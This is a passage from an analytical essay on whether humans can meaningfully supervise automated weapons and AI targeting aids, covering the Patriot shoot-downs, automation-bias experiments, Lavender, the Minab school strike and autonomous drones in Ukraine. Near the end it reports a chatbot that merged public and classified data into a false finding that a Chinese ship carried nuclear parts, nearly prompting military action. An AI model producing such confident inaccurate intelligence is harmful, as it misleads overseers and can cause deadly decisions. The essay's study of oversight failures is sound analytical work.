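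The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea only in part. Uber chose the crew size, the braking delay and the lack of checks, yet only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. But she had more control than Elish's term suggests. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but the NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds means she didn't have to respond instantly. She could have prevented the death by doing her job, but Uber could also have prevented it in several ways, and the NTSB listed the company's poor oversight among the contributing causes.

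Armed forces could easily repeat this division of blame. Suppose a navy cuts a watch team from three people to one, and the remaining sailor fails to notice an automatic gun tracking a passenger plane. An inquiry would find that a trained operator had a stop button and didn't press it. People who want a human supervisor for the sake of accountability would have someone to hold accountable, but punishing the sailor would not address the decision to cut the team.

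### What carries over to weapon operators

The limits on attention apply at least as much to people supervising weapons as to people supervising cars, and Mackworth's first subjects were military. A sentry gun or an air defence battery may go months without a real attack, and its software may handle most attacks correctly when they come. Its operator would therefore get even less practice at catching errors than a safety driver, who sees traffic all day.

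Armed forces have some advantages over car companies in keeping supervisors alert. They already run watches and inspect people on duty, and they can put several operators in a room and rotate them. Trained test crews are a better guide than owners of Level 2 cars to what such a team could do. The driving evidence also applies only to quiet periods. Once missiles are on their way, the danger shifts from boredom to the overload that Hill and Gerras describe.

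The most important difference between a safety driver and a weapon operator may be that the driver can see the road directly. Vasquez could have looked up and seen a woman with a bicycle, whatever the software had labelled her. If she had been able to see only a display of the software's conclusions, it would have shown a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, with no warning of a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Even perfect attention would not have saved Herzberg then. Many weapon operators rely on a similar display, so keeping them alert will help only if they also have an independent source of information, such as a camera feed or a radio link to troops nearby.

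Practice can slow the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. A battery crew could identify aircraft by hand for twenty minutes of each watch, with the weapon disconnected. Bainbridge advised against artificially making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. On a weapon, fake errors in the display could also lead someone to dismiss a real error as a drill.

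Bainbridge's main remedy for rare failures was an automatic alarm, and Volvo's braking system might have served as one in Tempe. The equivalent on a weapon would be a separate program that blocks a shot if the target sends a friendly identification signal or lies outside the permitted area. Boredom does not affect such a program, but someone still has to notice when it stops working, and it can block only the errors its designers thought of. The operator would have to catch the others, after a long watch in which the program had dealt with everything routine.

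## Can a person step in before the weapon acts?

An alert operator with a good camera feed can still run out of time to intervene. An air defence crew may face a dozen missiles at once, at a moment the enemy chose, whereas a safety driver watches one car.

### A time budget for one supervisor

A short calculation gives the number of targets one person can check. Let $W$ be the time between the first sign of an attack and the last moment when a decision can still make a difference. Let $D$ be the time the system needs to detect the targets and pass the information to the supervisor, and let $r$ be the time the supervisor needs to review one target. Rounded down, the number of targets the supervisor can review is

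$$n = \left\lfloor\frac{W-D}{r}\right\rfloor.$$

Suppose the window is 90 seconds, as in Michael's example of a hypersonic missile. If detection and communication take 10 seconds and each review takes 20, one person can check four targets. A larger salvo requires more people or shorter reviews:

| Incoming missiles | People needed for 20-second reviews | Seconds per missile if one person reviews them all |
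|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 4 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 2 |

Extra reviewers help less than the table suggests, because they have to agree on who checks which missile. Distance also slows review. If a battery has to ask a headquarters for permission and the exchange takes a minute, one person can check only one target.

A person's time to step in runs out before the missile arrives, because the interceptor has to fly out to meet it. If the missile were 90 seconds from impact and the interceptor needed 30 seconds to reach it, one person would have 60 seconds, enough to check two targets instead of four.

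A commander who has too many targets to review one by one can approve them as a group, as Hill and Gerras predict, but that also approves an attack on any friendly jet flying among them. The commander can also let the system fire by itself, or have the software send only doubtful targets to a person. This last option saves a lot of time, but it works only if the software can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

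Stopping an automatic weapon takes time too. Scharre attributes the delay to the time messages take to travel and the time people take to realize that something is wrong and work out what to do. If a gun starts on a new target every 10 seconds and the officer needs 25 seconds to halt it, the gun will have attacked three wrong targets before it stops, though the officer may have saved a fourth.

### When nobody responds

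Requiring a person's approval for an attack and giving them only a veto both put that person in charge of the weapon. But if the person does nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one subject only to a veto attacks.

The American Patriot air defence system has two modes. John Hawley, who worked on the system for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist for the US Army, describes both in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, which adds some seconds to the time available to step in.

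An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Twenty objects approach a base. Nineteen are missiles and one is a friendly aircraft, but the software has labelled all twenty as missiles. The supervisor has time to review only four, picks them at random and judges each one correctly.

| | Duty to approve | Power to veto |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the base fires at | 3.8 on average | 19 |
| Missiles the base ignores | 15.2 on average | 0 |
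| Chance of firing at the friendly aircraft | 0 | 80 percent |

The supervisor is equally skilled in both columns. The results differ only because of what happens to the 16 objects nobody looked at.

A safety driver can veto what the car does, but if the driver does nothing, the car carries on, as it did in Tempe. Engineers can make a car safer by having it stop at the roadside when the driver fails to respond. A ship under missile attack has no such safe fallback, because the missile would keep coming if the ship's defences stopped.

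On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the jet but did not expect Iraq to attack them. The ship's Phalanx gun could have fired by itself, but it was on standby, and the ship fired at neither missile.

Some trains have a device that stops them unless the driver keeps responding. A weapon could have a similar device that let it fire by itself only while an operator regularly pressed a button to confirm they were present. This would stop the weapon from firing by itself after the operator had left the room or passed out. It would do little about an operator who pressed the button out of habit, and on a ship like the Stark it could switch off the defences during an attack.

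### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

According to Hawley, the logic behind Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There is little friendly traffic at that height, and almost any risk of error seemed tolerable in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

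That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for a person to handle each step. The Army left the war impressed with automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of relying on it, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

In March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and calculated that it was heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query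 that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

Most of the reasons for the mistake were in place before that minute began:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so it was very broad. The inquiry thought it should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about.
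- The battery could not send a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The inquiry described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters. People still launched the missile. Hawley blames both 2003 accidents on the Army's faith in automatic mode, but in the Tornado case a crew had to act on the machine's mistake.

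The crew had a minute to assess one target, enough time for three 20-second reviews, but they had no full picture of the airspace to check it against. The inquiry found that with that picture, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly jet with a broken transmitter.

The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile would have killed a crew that waited too long. The inquiry called the crew fully trained, while a US Central Command report, quoted by FlightGlobal, described them as newly trained. Both descriptions can be true, because the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and taught them little about false alarms.

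To give people another chance to check a target, commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made them ready. ARI cites the next accident as an example of a precaution that failed, and Hawley explains how it failed.

Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker had no real missile to find and picked up a US Navy F-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly, The Register (2004) reported.

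Once the order had moved the launchers from standby to ready, the system would fire unless someone stopped it, whereas before it would fire only if someone acted.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thinks that the board judged with hindsight and that the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do. By his count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war were against friendly aircraft.

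The Air Force responded by requiring the batteries to get its permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says there is often too little time to get permission against a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one.

General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley mainly wants crews to train on hard cases before that minute comes, so that they know when to distrust the machine. Without this training, he argues, Patriot is a "de facto fully automated system" whatever mode it is set to.

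The Army started teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together, and that operators who interfere too much can also be a danger. He therefore does not conclude that a person should approve every shot. But he complains that Patriot offers little between full automation and approving each shot, because operators have few points at which they can influence the system in automatic mode. If they could, for instance, leave it automatic against ballistic missiles but require approval for everything slower, they would have fewer targets to review. That option would not have saved White, since the false track looked like a ballistic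 missile.

### Crews that misread the situation

The Patriot accidents began with bad data, but the USS *Vincennes* had largely correct data when it shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Its Aegis system recorded that the approaching aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. But crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, and the captain ordered the attack.

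The airliner had taken off only about seven minutes earlier, and the ship was in a gunfight with Iranian boats. The crew also had reason to fear holding fire too long, because they knew what had happened to the Stark the year before.

Machine design, as well as human error, seems to have played a part in the *Vincennes* shoot-down. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, someone had to read its altitude twice and compare the numbers. An upward arrow on the display would have taken less than a second to read and might have given the captain a reason to hesitate. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shoot-downs to argue that flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software contribute to accidents.

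The crew of another American warship made a similar mistake in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea from missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Its crew mistook two returning US Navy jets for enemy missiles and fired at both, hitting one. They had identified that jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. No one was killed or seriously injured.

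The Navy published its investigation a year later. Its investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, and thought that people at several levels could have prevented it. According to Seawaves, they also blamed a lack of joint training and "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that too few people challenged the captain's picture of what was happening.

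There was a chance to step in afterwards too. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a voice on the radio saying, "Stop shooting at us." Over the next few minutes, word spread among the carrier group's staff that this might be friendly fire, but nobody gave an order, even though they had a working radio. A time budget is a count of how many decisions fit into a window, based on the assumption that someone will make them.

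Friendly fire has continued in 2026. In March, early in the Iran war, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E jets. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that on 4 December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 after a series of Iranian drone and missile attacks near the Strait of Hormuz, and that the pilot ejected safely. The military is still investigating that case, so it is too early to know whether automation contributed.

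These accidents don't show how often supervisors fail, because a shoot-down leads to an inquiry, while a crew that correctly ignores a false alarm may leave only a line in a log. They do suggest that giving supervisors more time is not always enough. More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but the Gettysburg's captain needed better information about what was in the air, and the officer who gave the order to the Patriot launchers needed to know which mode they were in.

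### When jamming cuts the link

A supervisor who has plenty of time can still do nothing once jamming has cut the link to the weapon.

Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the drone does after losing contact. It can turn back or crash somewhere harmless, which fits a rule that a person must approve each attack. Or it can carry on, leaving the pilot unable to veto an attack for the rest of the flight. The first option gives the enemy a reason to jam the signal, and an army that expects jamming on most missions would lose most of its drones that way.

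By early 2026, both sides in Ukraine were using drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi explains why jamming may become less effective against drones that guide themselves.

The danger to pilots, like jamming, pushes armies toward autonomy. Andrew Kramer (2026) of The New York Times writes in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that pilots have become prime targets. A drone that needs no pilot keeps people out of that danger. Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without radio. The cable limits where a drone can go, but it sometimes lets an army defeat jamming while keeping a person in control.

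Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that until recently both armies used machine vision at scale only for the final approach, after an operator had picked the target. Once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer turn the drone away, even if a child runs out beside the chosen truck in the last few seconds. But a person has at least looked at the truck and decided to attack it.

### What is known about the autonomous attacks

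Two reports from Ukraine go further, and describe drones that chose their targets and killed people. The evidence for them is very uneven.

The earlier attack supposedly took place around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The story became public only in June 2026. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz links to New Scientist's report of the attack and says it killed at least two combatants.

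The claim comes from one named person, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He may know what happened because he works in the industry, but he also stands to gain from a story about how well drones work. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test, and officially it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. There is better evidence for a different test. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces were trying out AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those trials.

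There is much more evidence about the second attack. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer's report, published in August, is the original source of the claim that AI guided the drone.

Ukrainian investigators told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Once it was close, it was supposed to pick its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. Wreckage from this attack and others in the city contained small commercial Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with a pilot. One computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could read what kinds of targets the software had learned to recognise.

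Parts of this account have support from outside Ukraine's government. Reporters photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its products. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and said this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. But Nvidia's confirmation does not establish what the software did, and Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Readers must rely on officials and experts from a country at war with Russia for the claims about that drone's code and missing antennas.

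How much the drone decided is also debatable. A person picked the gas station, and the tanks at a single named gas station are arguably a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition. Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees it differently, because the operators chose a category of target and never saw what was there when the drone arrived.

The drone hit a wall on its way to the gas station and exploded, killing those three people. As far as anyone knows, it was not targeting them. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the wall or noticed people nearby, but might also have hit the wall or flown on to the tanks and caused a larger explosion.

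Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify afterwards what it saw or targeted. That may well be true of the attack near Chasiv Yar, for which no flight records are known. In Zaporizhzhia, though, investigators recovered at least some of the drone's instructions because its computer was unencrypted. To learn from its mistakes, an army could make its drones record what they see, though the recordings would often burn with the drone.

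Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these test flights at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the officials are right, the people who launched the drone meant it to attack a gas station in a city. A human supervisor with a perfect link to the drone and ten minutes to think could have stopped the attack, but would have done so only if they disagreed with the order.

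## Do people check the targets that software proposes?

Staff who plan air strikes usually have more time than a Patriot crew. They may have hours to look at a target, or years if it is a fixed site such as a military base, and no strike happens until a person approves it. If human review fails even under these conditions, lack of time can't be the only reason.

Many of these staff now work from targets that a decision support system has found, ranked or summarised. Their approval protects people on the ground only if they would notice a wrong target and reject it.

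### How reviewers come to accept a wrong target

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the software raised no alarm. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a clinic that the software has labelled a barracks. An error of omission can happen when the software doesn't flag that its file on the building is ten years old, since the reviewer may never think to ask.

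Reviewers can also lose sight of where information came from. In Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes this worse because people feel confident in an assessment more easily while seeing much less of the data behind it. For instance, three reports that all rest on one intercepted phone call can look like three confirmations once software merges them into a paragraph.

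Better software may encourage these errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier studies, which found that people made more of them with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Similarly, people lose attention when they watch a machine that rarely fails.

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and her colleagues give the USS *Vincennes* as an example, though its crew may have misread the ship's poorly designed displays rather than distrusted the system.

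### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city residents.

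Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the pictures left out some of the aircraft's features. An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer.

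The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and the advice was either right or wrong. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, no adviser was available and participants' first answers were final. The researchers assigned the conditions at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with an adviser. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much they had used it:

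| Background in AI | Switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People with no background in AI are wary of it, people with some background rely on it too much, and experts know when to question it.

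People switched most often when the adviser was described as an extensively tested human analyst, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. Participants who initially had little trust in AI paid less attention to how well tested it was. People who got every practice round right followed the AI 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every round wrong.

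These rates show how often people switched, which was not always a mistake because the adviser was often right. There is some evidence that knowledge of AI helped people tell good advice from bad. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy after a correction from the AI rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

The task was also very hard for most participants, who averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. It is reasonable for someone who can't tell the aircraft apart to take the advice of a well-tested program, but less reasonable for a trained analyst to give up a correct judgement. The expert end of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

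### Future officers at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

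The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates rose to 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The cadets made these errors even though they could see the aircraft for themselves.

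The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI, so they may not show that too little trust is a far bigger problem than too much. The researchers write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, with an AI adviser in 44 percent of them. That makes about 519 rounds with an adviser, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer was right, the AI agreed and the cadet sensibly kept it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

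Cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians switched about equally often for both. Kahn and her colleagues consider this a sign of good training. In the experiment, though, the adviser's description was unrelated to whether its advice was right. An army that exaggerated a program's test results might mislead its best-trained officers most.

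The comparison can't prove that military training made the difference. The civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent. The cadets were also volunteers from one course, and none had the experience of a working targeting officer.

Both experiments tested only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to overlook a problem that the adviser had failed to flag. Participants also had to give an answer before hearing the advice. A targeting officer who sees the software's label first has no earlier judgement to defend, and may accept the label more easily than the cadets accepted the advice.

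### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli program that searches intelligence data for suspected militants. Many claims about it come from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine in 2024. As Keating recounts, the magazine reported that in the early days of the Gaza war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

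The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and her colleagues, however, describe Lavender as a source of targeting recommendations. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they think the account that officers had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

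If the officer's account is right, the review could hardly have worked. Checking that a target is a man would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had never joined Hamas. In a list of 1,000 names with a 10 percent error rate, about 100 people would be listed by mistake, and one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve the whole list in five and a half hours. Ten officers could have spent five minutes on each name and finished in a little over eight hours. Five minutes might not be enough to re-examine the intelligence on a person, but the example suggests that keeping reviews as short as 20 seconds would have been largely a choice.

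If Kahn and her colleagues are right, automation bias may not be the main problem. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong and orders strikes anyway is not trusting the machine too much. Training reviewers to be sceptical would change little, because their rules already allow these errors. Whoever decided how certain the software's identifications had to be would be best placed to prevent the resulting deaths.

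Lavender's reviewers may have caught some errors. Outsiders would need to know how many names the reviewers rejected, and how many of those rejections were correct, to judge how well they did. The public accounts don't establish either number.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school was beside or inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that American targeting staff still listed as a military site.

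In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress wanted to see the results of the military's investigation. By late September, the Pentagon had not released the results, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Outsiders therefore know about the causes mainly from officials who spoke to reporters.

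Those officials agree that the data was old. ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, says that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019, years before the strike, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. The warning did not reach the people who approved the strike.

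The role of the Maven Smart System is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said in March that people had made the mistake. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance, and was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades. If so, Maven may not have proposed it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

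The officials who described the Pentagon's findings in September attributed a larger role to Maven. They said some Central Command staff had relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

These accounts are compatible. Some people let the data go out of date, and others may then have failed to check it because they thought the software would. That would be an error of omission, which the two experiments did not test.

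Reviewers had several more chances after 2019. Military lawyers examine the target list, and people normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to Albergotti's sources, a reviewer who noticed something odd would usually have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who had only the old information had little reason to be suspicious, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison.

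It is also unclear how carefully anyone checked this target. According to Military Times, members of Congress asked in March whether a human had verified it, and were still waiting for an answer. Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer, wrote in *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) that people had validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. If he is right, the case reflects worse on human review, because the reviewers checked the target and still missed the school. Fecteau blames bad intelligence rather than AI, but he warns that reviewers increasingly confirm a model's reasoning when they should challenge it.

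The number of targets may also have mattered, though the speed of the strikes can't explain why a file stayed wrong for years. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Hill and Gerras predicted the same bottleneck.

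A longer-running cause may be a shortage of people. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Bloomberg also blamed staffing cuts in its investigation.

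Cummings considers the Tomahawk reliable enough to certify for use against fixed targets, and these accounts contain no evidence that the missiles missed. As in Belgrade, people aimed an accurate weapon at the wrong place.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 2026) disclosed the incident in September. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that the incident had almost started a war.

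Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* summarises CNN's account, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

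The second step may have done as much harm as the first. A colleague who saw a chatbot's answer might have asked what the answer was based on, but the finished report looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources, so its readers had no obvious reason to check them again.

Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and two others said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, learned that AI had helped produce the report, and stopped the operation.

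This account rests entirely on unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not comment, according to *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), an advocacy newsletter. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, whether it posed any threat, or which chatbot the analyst had used. It is also unclear why the officials looked again.

Human review caught this error, but very late. The analyst could have caught it earlier by comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest, and the analyst's superiors could have asked for the evidence before sending out the report. The officials who did catch it may have been more careful because boarding a Chinese ship is rare and dangerous. A single building among a thousand targets is unlikely to get the same attention from senior officials, even if a mistake there would kill more people than a mistaken boarding.

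### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is to give reviewers independent information and make them use it. Kahn and her colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a program's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

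Independent information would also have addressed the known errors in Minab and on the Chinese ship. A second reviewer who read the same old file on the Minab compound would probably have approved the target too. Someone with a recent photograph and no label could have identified the site as a school. An army could require reviewers to record what a site appears to be before they see the software's answer, much as participants did in the experiments. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and it works only if the photograph is recent.

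More time helps mainly when people use it to check the target. In the nine-country experiment, participants relied on the adviser slightly more in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. The minimum decision time that ARI wants from Congress might have helped an officer who had 20 seconds per name. It would have done little in Minab unless someone had used the time to look for newer images.

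Evidence is mixed on whether displaying uncertainty helps. The cadets responded to a description of how well tested the adviser was, while civilians of the same age largely ignored it. A confidence score can also measure the wrong thing, since software could be 99 percent sure that a building matches its database entry when the entry is out of date. For a fixed target, the date of the last image and the name of the person who checked it would probably be more useful to a reviewer. Displaying a 10 percent error rate also won't stop commanders who have already decided to accept it.

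Inspectors could at least measure how well a review works by planting test errors. Suppose they add 40 false files to 1,000 real ones, such as a file that lists a clinic as the military base it used to be. The targeting team rejects 12 of the 40 false files, or 30 percent, and also finds 6 errors in the real files. If the team catches real errors at the same rate, the real files contained about 20 errors and the team missed about 14. The true numbers would be higher if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones.

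Neither experiment tested whether planted errors make reviewers more careful. Planting errors could also get people killed if a false file slipped into the real list, so inspectors would have to run the test before anyone could send the list to a weapon. Reviewers might also mistake a real error for a test, as with fake errors on a weapon's display.

A daily limit on approvals has no direct experimental support here either, but the staff it would require is easy to calculate. If a proper check takes an hour, one analyst can do eight a day, so checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 125 analysts. Kahn and her colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty analysts could check 160 targets a day. If a war were to open with 1,000 strikes on fixed sites, they could start checking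 a week or two earlier, then repeat a shorter check just before the attack. The limit would be a much greater handicap against mobile launchers, which may leave before an analyst has finished.

A limit on approvals may also be less of a military disadvantage than it seems. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and that the Iran war had not proved them right. But a limit doesn't guarantee careful work, because an officer allowed 100 approvals a day can still spend only 20 seconds on each.

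### Changes after Minab

US Central Command responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Palantir upgraded Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

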